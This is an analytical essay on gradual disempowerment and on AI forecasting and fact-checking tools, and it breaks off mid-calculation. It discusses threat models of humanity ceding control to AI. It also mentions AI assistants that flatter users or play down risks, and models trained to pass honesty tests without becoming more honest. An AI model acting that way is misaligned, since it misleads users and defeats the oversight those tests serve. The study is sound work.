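Suppose two firms each pay their workers 20 million a year, and AI could do the same work for 12 million, saving each firm 8 million. The workers spend half their wages on the two firms' products and find no other income if they lose their jobs. One firm's layoffs therefore remove 10 million in sales, 5 million from each firm. Each firm starts with a profit of 10 million. The last two columns include a tax of 5 million on any firm that automates.

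| Who automates | A's profit | B's profit | A's profit with tax | B's profit with tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only A | 13 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Only B | 5 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Both | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

Without the tax, each firm earns more by automating, whatever the other does. If B keeps its workers, A earns 13 million by automating instead of 10 million. If B automates, A earns 8 million by automating too, instead of 5 million. Both firms therefore automate and earn 8 million each, although each would have earned 10 million if both had held back. Neither firm is mistaken, so a better forecast wouldn't change what they do. A mere promise to hold back wouldn't help either, because each firm gains 3 million by breaking it.

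With the tax, holding back pays better in every case. Any inescapable penalty above 3 million would also work, including one in a binding contract between the firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies and find that only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. Universal basic income, for example, supports people who lose their jobs but leaves the firms' incentives unchanged. Understanding can still help if it reaches someone who can change the payoffs, such as a legislator.

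Better understanding can also help firms that deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose two firms each hold back from automating only as long as the other does, and one breach leads both to automate for good. A firm that breaks the arrangement gains 3 million once and loses 2 million in every later year. Holding back pays if the firm values next year's profit at 60% or more of this year's. With ten firms, each of which bears only a tenth of the sales losses it causes, the threshold rises to about 78%. Tools that let firms check what the others are doing would make such arrangements easier to keep.

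If AI cost 5 million instead of 12 million, both firms would earn 15 million by automating, more than they earn with their workers. Even owners who fully understood this would then have no reason to hold back, and only the workers, or a government acting for them, would want to stop the automation. The example also depends on workers not replacing the income they lose. If they quickly found equally good jobs, sales wouldn't fall and the firms would face no trap.

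### Institutions that know and look elsewhere

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) gives a reason besides competition that knowledge might change nothing. Institutions tend to deal with visible crises before larger hidden dangers, which the paper calls policy myopia. An institution may know that preventing an economic collapse would do far more good than managing this month's job losses, and still spend its money on the job losses because they get more attention. Each emergency uses up funds and analysts' time. Experts on long-term risks leave because their work keeps getting interrupted, and eventually nobody is left who can plan ahead. AI also makes recommendations so quickly that human deliberation looks like an unnecessary delay.

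In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as procedures for contesting AI decisions delay this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it. These figures come from a model, not observations of real institutions, so they are weak evidence about when this would happen. Sahoo's argument about budgets is more useful to people building epistemic tools. Accurate warnings from a forecasting system achieve little if the office receiving them lacks money or staff, so Sahoo recommends protected funding for prevention. Other proposals include reserving some important decisions for people even when AI would be faster, and restricting corporate political speech so that companies can't buy political influence.

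*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a follow-up post about the reception of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, describes a related problem among researchers. It says that very capable people follow the economic part of the argument, but when the argument turns to politics and culture, they retreat to technical details or treat the idea as a story they already know. If so, understanding an argument doesn't guarantee that someone takes its conclusion seriously, though some of these people may disagree with it.

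### What Kulveit and colleagues recommend

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy, and epistemic tools play a part in the first and third.

One proposal is to measure AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the share of popular culture that people create and the complexity of new laws. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar suggestion for armed forces, where humans might lose control before anyone notices. It proposes detecting this loss early with methods resembling time-series forecasting, though researchers would first need a clearer definition of disempowerment.

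The second approach is to limit AI's influence through mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue, restrictions on AI owning assets, and cultural norms that favour human agency. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. A country that adopts them gives up wealth, so the richest countries might end up being those where people have the least power.

The third is to strengthen human influence. The authors recommend investing in tools for cooperation, bargaining and forecasting, such as conditional prediction markets, where people bet on what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy. They also want faster and more representative democratic processes, AI output that people can understand, and AI delegates that can argue for a person's interests at the speed of other AI systems. But they warn that making influence easier isn't enough. A direct democracy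 might serve its citizens worse in the long run, because harmful changes in culture would affect policy more easily.

The fourth, which they call system-wide alignment, is research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving people. They think nobody yet has a convincing picture of such a society, or a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They support forecasting and deliberation tools, but only as a few items in a long list, and they don't estimate how much the tools would help.

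### The case for improving everything together

*'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* makes a more ambitious proposal. It starts from a premise close to Finnveden's "unforced errors", that almost nobody wants the world to end. If people destroy it anyway, it argues, they will have failed to solve collective action problems, steer institutions or find out what is true. It suggests that a society good enough at all three could largely eliminate the existential risks that people create, though the threshold may be high. Because AI would make unprecedented coordination possible as well as raising the danger, it suggests that building such a society might deserve even higher priority than technical alignment research.

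This is a better answer to the two-firm problem than understanding alone. Forecasts could show both firms where they are heading, negotiation tools could help them agree on a tax, and a well-run government could enforce it. The author suspects that the best version would have to give people direct influence and power as well as help with reasoning and coordination. The author thereby concedes much of Kulveit and colleagues' point about leverage.

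One difficulty he also lists is that governments may need more power to prevent disasters at the same time as voters need more control over them. Another is that people would still disagree about some things even with perfect information. For example, someone might understand the risk from AI but accept it in the hope that automated research will produce a cure before a relative dies.

One commenter doubts that any threshold exists beyond which society is safe for good, since improving its judgement is an endless task. The author agrees and settles for a tipping point after which people could keep solving new problems as they arise. Another commenter asks why the result wouldn't be a few well-coordinated factions, each honest internally but wrong about something important and hostile to the others. Nobody in the discussion answers this directly. Tools that improve reasoning only within groups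 wouldn't prevent such factions, so the objection is a reason to build tools that work between groups.

The most concrete objection is a comparison with the internet, which one commenter would have expected in 1980 to bring unprecedented coordination and sensible decisions, but which made things both better and worse. Another recalls that the early internet was surprisingly cooperative until companies began to optimise for engagement and Facebook found that rage increased it. The author expects AI to have similarly mixed effects by default. But he thinks the head of a leading AI company is more likely to worry about causing extinction than the head of a social media company is to worry about harming society. He also thinks AI may be easier to steer because a small number of people control it. In his view, much of the benefit would come from informing powerful decision-makers, which makes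 adoption easier but also leaves the outcome dependent on what those few people want.

### Critics of the gradual story

Several critics think Kulveit and colleagues exaggerate the danger. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people will still own capital even if nobody earns a wage, so the income from AI will go to human owners unless AI systems acquire property of their own. Governments could tax whatever AI systems earn. Most people might lose influence, but a few would keep it, so power would be concentrated rather than lost by all of humanity.

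The author also asks how the few dozen people who lead the United States, China and the main AI companies could lose control by accident. If researchers had solved alignment, these leaders could learn what was coming from truthful, superintelligent advisers and reach an agreement. They would deal with each other repeatedly, which favours cooperation for the reason given in the two-firm example. The author guesses that total disempowerment despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

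If this is right, premise 2 holds for people who already have power, provided their advisers are truthful. Better understanding helps everyone else much less, because a citizen without economic or military importance may understand events perfectly and still be unable to affect them.

The post then describes a stronger version of the gradual story, with about 20 leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries. People profit from using slightly misaligned AI and adopt ideologies that justify it. Good epistemic tools exist, but few people want them. Most prefer assistants that play down the risks, and they ignore rigorous studies showing that these assistants reason worse.

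Handing over decisions might also be desirable. The same author thinks it could be a grave mistake to withhold control from aligned AI that is wiser and less selfish than people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. On these views, a drop in human participation doesn't reliably show that people have lost control, so statistics that count only the decisions made by AI could raise false alarms.

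In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique published in August 2026, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual catastrophe include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. In these accounts, the public slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Past technologies provoked organised resistance, such as the Luddites' attacks on textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so AI will probably spread through them at different speeds. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of transformative AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development.

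His examples include the 2023 strike in which the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on AI. A contract that bound every film studio would work like the penalty in the two-firm example, because no studio could gain by breaking the rules. Organised workers may therefore be able to act on their understanding in a way that Kulveit and colleagues neglect.

But resistance can fail. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also emphasises that people act on their interpretation of events, whether or not it is accurate, as when a false rumour causes a run on a healthy bank. Epistemic tools could help an angry public identify the real cause of its troubles, but they would have little effect if the public didn't trust them.

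### Whether there is time

Even useful tools have to spread before people lose the power to act on what the tools show them. When a commenter raised this about *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, its author agreed that the plan fails if AI takeoff is really fast. But he thought Anthropic's Claude 4 might already be good enough for uses in which everyone needs their own AI. Uses that require stronger AI, such as international negotiation and the oversight of AI companies, need far fewer users. Developers have since released stronger models, so if he was right, the main delay now is adoption.

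By some forecasts, there is little time to change course. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed four-fifths of that chance between 2030 and 2040. Some companies are already acting quickly. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Critch's estimate is a personal judgement, and Dorsey's explanation of his own layoffs is weak evidence about other firms.

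If the change is slow, people have time to learn. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that much of the work can wait, because a gradual problem will become easier to understand as it develops and people could use powerful AI to respond. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. During that stage, people would still hold positions in which they could use what they learned from the tools. Jedlička thinks the mechanisms he describes could operate over years or decades, though sudden unrest could interrupt a long quiet period.

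The case for waiting depends on people noticing the problem while they can still respond. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will, because the process may weaken the means of correcting it and cause harms that nobody recognises in advance. Better measurement would therefore be worth having early even if most other tools could wait.

How fast the tools spread compared with how fast decisions are handed to AI matters more than the date of either alone. Suppose 2% of local governments use a good advisory tool and the share doubles every year. Half will use it after about 4.6 years. If 2% have also handed their main decisions to AI and that share doubles every six months, it will reach half after about 2.3 years. With a one-year head start, the tool would still take 3.6 years to reach half, more than a year after half the governments had handed over their main decisions.

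## Forecasting tools

Premise 3, that AI tools can supply the understanding people need, is easiest to test with forecasts, because people can later check them against what happened. By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best people on questions that resolve within weeks or months. But the questions raised by the failure stories take decades to resolve or never do, and nobody has shown that AI is accurate on those.

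### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually a general language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, running inside a program that leads it through a research process. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a trial of a forecaster built by FutureSearch. The blogger asked how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three helper agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it put the chance at 7%.

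A model's training data stops at some date, so the program usually begins by having the model write search queries, then fetches recent articles and discards the irrelevant ones. Searching in several rounds, with each result guiding the next search, works better than searching once. The model then reasons from this material, often starting from a base rate (how often similar events have happened before) and adjusting for what is different this time. For the question about colds, its reasons included the 200 or more viruses that cause them, 50 years of failed vaccine research and the lack of any routine national count of colds.

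A language model can give a different answer each time, so the program runs it repeatedly and combines the results. Suppose five runs give 5%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 40%, and the last run misread an article. The average is 13.4%, but the median, or middle value, is 7%. Many builders mix models from different companies because those models are less likely to make the same mistakes. Cassi AI, a forecasting company, also has another model analyse the reasoning before the system produces its final forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026).

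The last step is calibration. If the events that a system calls 70% likely have happened 78% of the time, the builder can correct for its caution. A common method, Platt scaling, works on the log-odds of a probability p, which are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)):

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The builder chooses the values of a and b that best fit past outcomes. If a is 0 and b is 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78% and a forecast of 30% becomes 22%.

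The choice of model has mattered more than any of these refinements. In early bot tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, simple programs running the newest models finished in the top five. By autumn 2025 most competitors used such models, and better programs began to make a difference. The five best bots beat a plain version of the same model by about as much as models improve in nine months.

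Developers can also test a system on past events by giving it only the information available at the time. This is fast, but the answers can leak, since a search may return an article written after the event and the model's training data may include the outcome. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues built an early forecasting system that came close to the accuracy of the human crowd but did not match it. Later that year, other researchers claimed to have beaten the crowd on 177 questions that had already resolved, but Halawi could not reproduce the result on different questions. Tests on events that haven't happened yet are therefore much stronger evidence.

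### Scoring rules

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and a forecast of 0.9 scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. If it doesn't happen, the same forecasts score 0.49 and 0.81. Raising a forecast from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore improves the score by 0.08 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.32 if it doesn't.

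A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is proper. For someone who believes the probability is p and reports f,

expected score = p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on f, and the first is smallest when f equals p. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and a worse score of 0.25 from reporting 0.9. If the score were the distance between forecast and outcome, the same person would expect 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1. That rule would train forecasters to exaggerate, much as the bad proxies in Christiano's stories reward the wrong behaviour.

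The Forecasting Research Institute converts Brier scores to a scale on which perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. Metaculus compares two sides by the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to what happened, which is also a proper scoring rule. Under this rule, if the bots gave 79% to an event that happened and the professionals gave it 80%, the bots would lose about 1.25 points.

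### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs the most direct comparison between people and AI at forecasting. Its *FutureEval* describes a tournament, held every four months, in which developers enter bots and hand-picked professional forecasters answer a subset of the same questions. Metaculus then compares a team of professionals with a team of the best bots. In May 2026 it published a synthesis of 11 analyses it had run since October 2024, and concluded that the professionals had won every comparison so far. In the spring of 2025 they led by 20 points a question, which is the difference in score between a forecast of 80% and one of about 65% for an event that then happens.

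But in results published later in 2026, the professionals' lead over the best bots was not statistically significant. Metaculus reported that the spring tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions about events between January and May, and that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 1.25 points a question. The 95% confidence interval ran from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead shrank to 0.26 points in the summer. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 94% of the time.

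In the summer, four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. The ten best bots were also far better than bots in general, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. Someone who picks an AI forecaster without checking its record can't assume it matches a professional.

### ForecastBench and the market price

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were far more accurate than most. Epoch AI notes that the systems can't have learned the outcomes in training, because the outcomes are still unknown when the systems answer. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the other half from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict.

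In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Cassi's system had the highest overall score and was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data give no reason to reject equal accuracy, though they don't prove it. The institute says the overlapping confidence intervals fit parity better than an AI lead.

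The human sample in this comparison is old and small. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark, reports that 39 superforecasters answered once, on 21 July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions and 521 of their data questions have resolved. The AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

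Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and barely updated their answers, although discussion and updating normally make them more accurate. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasts, but the details of the design support its complaint. A reader of an earlier Forecasting Research Institute post thought the benchmark instead favours people, because it compares a single AI forecast with the median of a crowd, and crowd medians tend to be more accurate than single forecasts.

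Another problem is that both people and AI systems could see the market price when they answered, so an AI system could do well by repeating it. Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. None was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both beat the market when tested alone. Testing them alone is reasonable because other people had singled them out beforehand. On their 57 questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the market.

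Dominus also reports that ForecastBench tested its own simple models with and without the market price. On the institute's scale from 0 to 100, they scored 68 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is little better than always answering 50%. These models couldn't search for news, so the result is weak evidence about the best systems. But most of the questions in the failure stories have no market price to copy, so accuracy without one is the more relevant measure.

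### The Metaculus Cup

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Hundreds of people and bots competed, forecasting such things as the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

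| Comparison | Human side | AI side | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureEval, spring 2026 | Team of 10 professionals | Team of the 10 best bots | A subset of 297 | Professionals ahead by 1.25 points, not significant |
| FutureEval, summer 2026 | Team of 10 professionals | Team of the 10 best bots | A subset of the season's questions | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points, not significant |
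| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Median of 39 superforecasters in 2024 | Single systems | 57 market and 521 data questions for the humans | Best system statistically level |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Individual entrants | Individual bots | About 50 a season | AI first, second and fifth |

Professionals can narrowly lead in FutureEval while an AI wins the Cup because the two contests measure different things. Anyone can enter the Cup, so its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. It has only about 50 questions and hundreds of entrants, so the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as skilled. Entrants also earn more points the longer their forecasts stay close to the truth, which favours a bot that can update every forecast daily over a person with other work to do.

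FutureEval combines the forecasts of a team, which cancels many individual mistakes. Suppose each of ten professionals typically misses the true probability by 10 percentage points, a bot misses it by 6, and all their errors are independent. The bot will tend to beat each professional, but the professionals' average misses by only 10 ÷ √10, or about 3 points, so the team will tend to beat the bot. Real forecasters share some errors, which reduces this advantage, and averaging also helps a team of bots.

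Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares the Cup to an exhibition match. Its author wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close. An AI can do a week's research in half an hour, and Preseen's system read election results in Amharic to answer one question. Even so, judging by all these contests, the best systems and the best human forecasters seem too close to separate on short-range questions.

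### People forecasting with AI help

In a trial with 991 participants, access to an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. That model is now several generations old, and a newer assistant may help an ordinary person more. But because the assistant was much weaker than today's best systems, the trial can't show whether a person still adds anything to those systems' forecasts.

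Professional forecasters already use AI, so the human scores in recent contests don't measure unaided judgement. *Hindustan Times* reports that Yann Riviere, who forecasts for the British company Mantic, treats its AI as another professional who helps him improve his predictions. Good Judgment uses AI to write questions and reports but keeps people involved in all its work for clients. In a small sample of that work, Good Judgment has not found that language models match superforecasters.

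### Forecasts and scenarios on demand

So far, AI forecasts have mostly benefited people who can make money from them. Hedge funds have been the quickest buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, although the start-up Mantic has also worked for the British government. *Design sketches* (February 2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes tools that would give many more people "strategic awareness", an accurate picture of their situation and options.

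One forecasting tool is "ambient superforecasting", which lets a person type a question about the future as easily as they search the web. Someone might ask how good British AI will be in two years. The system turns this vague question into several precise ones and checks some of them with the user. A model trained for forecasting finds similar past cases, searches for current information and estimates probabilities. The user gets a summary, an explanation of how the precise questions differ from what they had in mind, and a warning if the system has a poor record on the subject.

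Metaculus's Autocast is an early AI forecasting tool that takes almost any question. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes using it to ask about a war between the United States and China and about whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Such a tool will return a number for both, but nobody can yet check its record on questions like the second.

"Scenario planning on tap" would show how a situation might develop after a possible action. A user describes the situation and the action. The system identifies the main actors and simulates their decisions in ordinary language, while a "game master" model estimates the effects of each decision. The system repeats the simulation hundreds of times, then reports how often each outcome occurred and where a small change could have altered the result. A minister could use it to compare a tax on AI with a limit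 on what AI may own.

These simulations are harder to check than forecasts. If 300 of 500 simulated futures end in a financial crisis, the chance of a crisis isn't necessarily 60%, because the game master may make the same mistake in every run. Forethought admits that the output could be a set of coherent stories that miss how the world works, and that nobody can test a scenario about 2030 until 2030. It suggests replaying historical cases and comparing near-term results with forecasts. But a tool that makes people consider more possibilities could be useful without being accurate, as scenario exercises have long been.

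Forethought's remaining sketch, which concerns the present, describes automated open-source intelligence, meaning analysis based on public information. A reader could click on a politician's statement and see the likely motives behind it, with evidence for each. Forethought hopes that such tools would help people notice gradual disempowerment, which is hard to stop if nobody sees it. It also warns that they could help people scheme, and that if more computing power gives better foresight, the rich could use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. It judges that the tools would do more good than harm overall, but this judgement depends on broad access.

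### Questions that resolve late or never

A government worried about Christiano's stories would want to know whether people will still be able to correct AI-run institutions in 2045, and which policies would help. These questions differ in several ways from those in the contests.

The Metaculus Cup covers events about four months ahead. ForecastBench includes longer questions, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that most of the questions resolved so far are the shortest ones. Events further ahead are harder to forecast. A 2015 study led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days in advance about as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days in advance. That advantage is impressive, but both horizons are under a year.

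In 2022, researchers tried to study longer-range forecasting through the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term dangers to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups equally accurate on the 38 near-term questions that could be scored by mid-2025. The tournament's most important questions remain open, and even when one resolves, the outcome will be weak evidence of who was right. For example, if one person gave a catastrophe a 10% chance and another gave it 20%, and it doesn't happen, the outcome favours the first person only by a ratio of 0.9 to 0.8.

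Policy choices often depend on conditional questions (what will happen if something else does). Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Even a correct conditional forecast can still mislead. Suppose a government will tax automation only if layoffs are already severe. Unemployment will then be higher in futures with the tax than without it, even if the tax saves jobs. Anyone using the forecast to choose a policy has to separate the effect of the tax from the conditions that led to it.

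The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch what follows. This lets them measure a causal effect directly and compare it with the AI's forecast. The real world is much harder to predict than a game, but the experiment may show how much accuracy falls from ordinary to conditional to causal questions.

Forecasters have been unusually bad at predicting AI progress. Both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated it. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a summer 2026 estimate of a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, that year. Some experts see these misses as one large correlated error, since a surprise in one AI ability tends to come with surprises in others, and think it may not recur. Others suspect that the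 usual method of starting from historical base rates works badly for AI. If they are right, forecasting tools are weakest on one of the subjects that matter most to the argument for building them.

Vague questions may be the most serious difficulty. To score a forecast about whether people still understand their institutions, someone has to replace that question with a measurable one, such as what share of corporate decisions AI makes. The forecaster then learns to predict the substitute. In the CompStat case, the official figures showed a much larger fall in crime than officers believed had happened. A system asked to forecast those figures would have scored perfectly by predicting the exaggerated fall, and training on such questions would have made it better at predicting what the police would report.

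Accurate short-range forecasts are still useful. People can ask whether an institution will publish an audit next year, or whether a regulator will overrule an AI system within six months, and treat the answers as early signs of a longer trend. But they need their own theory of what those signs mean, and no leaderboard measures how good that theory is.

### Whether forecasts change decisions

Even accurate forecasts on the right questions are of little use if nobody acts on them. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), a post on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, makes this criticism. Its author, who once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold, estimates that effective altruist donors have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He sees no clear improvement in decisions from that money, while other charities can point to hens freed from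 cages and lives saved from malaria. He thinks people like forecasting because it is an enjoyable game that feels useful, for example when they spend an evening correcting a market from 57% to 53%.

A simple calculation shows when a correction matters. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and would fully prevent a loss of 100. Taking it is worthwhile if

probability of the loss × 100 > 10

that is, if the probability is above 10%. A new forecast helps only if it moves someone across that line.

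| Old forecast | New forecast | Best choice before | Best choice after | Average saving if the new forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | Take the precaution | Take the precaution | 0 |
| 12% | 8% | Take the precaution | Skip it | 2 |
| 12% | 2% | Take the precaution | Skip it | 8 |

The move from 30% to 20% is worth nothing to this decision-maker, although it is as large as the move from 12% to 2%. The move from 12% to 8% changes the choice but saves only 2, because the two options were nearly equal. Someone whose precaution costs 25 would choose differently at 20% than at 30%, so a public forecast can be useful to others even when it doesn't change the choice of the person who commissioned it.

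A superforecaster who works for the charity adviser Founders Pledge makes a similar point in the replies. He knows of no important institution that would respond differently to a 63% forecast than to a 65% one, so he doubts that further gains in precision are worth pursuing. He thinks forecasting is useful mostly because it makes people state their disagreements, split a problem into parts and update their views as events unfold. If he is right, people who get only the final number from a machine would miss much of the benefit.

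The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replies that the institute's work has informed AI companies' safety policies and that it has advised senior American security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. His clearest public example is Coefficient Giving's grant programme for better AI benchmarks, which the institute's 2022 tournament helped to inspire. A forecaster at the Swift Centre, which applies forecasting to real decisions, says the centre is advising a British minister's team on a central policy. He agrees that donors spent too much on platforms and research, and thinks they neglected this kind of direct help. Coefficient Giving had closed its separate Forecasting Fund by then.

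These replies make it plausible that forecasts sometimes change decisions, but they come mostly from people who work in forecasting, and outsiders can't check the confidential cases. A decision-maker who cites a forecast might have made the same choice without it. The critic's evidence is also incomplete, because there is no count of victims for an avoided disaster to compare with the lives saved from malaria.

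Cheaper forecasts could be worth buying even if they rarely change a decision. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. Suppose the units in the example are thousands of dollars, so that moving from 12% to 8% saves $2,000 on average. That saving wouldn't justify a $10,000 forecast. But if only one AI forecast in 50 led to such a change, the average saving would be $40 per forecast, still more than its price. The calculation leaves out the time people spend on the answers and the harm from bad forecasts that lead them to a worse decision.

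Experiments may provide direct evidence of how forecasts affect decisions. One participant in the discussion, who works on a platform that collects forecasts of social science results, was planning a randomised trial to measure this effect. Such a trial could compare the choices of officials who receive forecasts with those of officials who don't, a comparison that accuracy contests don't make.

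## Tools for checking and making sense of claims

Premise 3 covers the present as well as the future. Before people can ask where their institutions are heading, they need to know whether what a minister or a company tells them is true. In December 2025, Forethought published sketches of five tools that could help: community notes for everything, rhetoric highlighting, reliability tracking, epistemic virtue evaluations and provenance tracing. Most of these exist only as prototypes, if at all. The big exception is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts. AI now writes more than half of the notes that X shows to readers.

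### Five sketches

Community notes for everything would extend X's system to the whole web. The software uses the page someone is reading and a record of which notes earlier readers found helpful. One AI system drafts a short note with sources, and another predicts whether a broad consensus of readers would approve of it. If it predicts approval, a small card appears beside the claim before anyone has rated the note, and readers' ratings later show whether the prediction was right. Forethought guesses that this would cost 1 to 10 cents for a passage the length of a tweet, which is trivial if thousands of people read it. People could game the system by organising crowds to rate notes dishonestly, as they already do on X.

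Rhetoric highlighting deals with smaller faults, such as selective quotation, loaded language and misused statistics. The software reads a text and the works it cites, splits the text into explicit and implied claims, underlines the worst faults and explains each in a line. For an hour of reading, checking every sentence five times would use about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that AI companies charge for) and cost at least $1, possibly hundreds of dollars, so Forethought expects people to reserve it for important or widely read texts. It could also help honest writers check their own drafts, but a dishonest one could reword a sentence until the underlining disappeared, or mislead readers by omitting facts, which leaves no faulty sentence to underline.

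Reliability tracking sorts a public figure's past statements into factual claims, predictions and promises. An AI system then compares the claims with primary sources, the predictions with later events and the promises with what the person did. Readers see a separate rating for each type of statement and can inspect the method. The easiest way to game the ratings is to make mostly safe predictions. A pundit who gets 95 safe predictions right and five controversial ones wrong is still 95% accurate. Others might delete old statements that now look bad. Forethought would therefore also record who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. For disputed subjects, it suggests letting users choose which sources to trust, but two readers could then see different ratings for the same politician, which would weaken the shared standard for shaming liars.

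Epistemic virtue evaluations test AI systems instead of people. A tester gives a model two versions of a question that differ in one respect, such as whether the company accused of wrongdoing is the model's own developer or a rival. If the verdict changes, the model is biased. The same method can detect sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Another test, for what Forethought calls "pedantic mode", lists every claim a careful reader could find in an answer and penalises the model for any that could be read as false. The results would go into public rankings for journalists and others who compare models. Developers could train their models to pass the tests without making them more honest elsewhere, so Forethought suggests changing the tests from time to time.

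Provenance tracing takes any claim and returns a tree of the sources behind it, with a reliability score for each link. A reader could follow a newspaper's figure back through a press release and a report to a survey of 40 people. Groups could inflate the scores by citing one another in circles, so the software would have to detect this. Forethought also warns that errors accumulate when AI systems build on the output of other AI systems. If each of five links is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 77% of the time.

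### When honesty pays

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changes in what people say in the first place. It describes two equilibria that a society can settle into. In a high-honesty equilibrium, most public statements are honest, people disapprove of dishonest ones, and someone usually finds it worthwhile to investigate a suspected lie. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lies are so common that nobody punishes them much, and people keep lying. Honest societies should be better at noticing catastrophic risks, and it should be harder for someone to gain power in them through manipulation. Forethought claims only that the tools could "at least conceivably" help bring about the high-honesty equilibrium.

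A simple calculation shows what this would take. Lying pays if

gain from the lie > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

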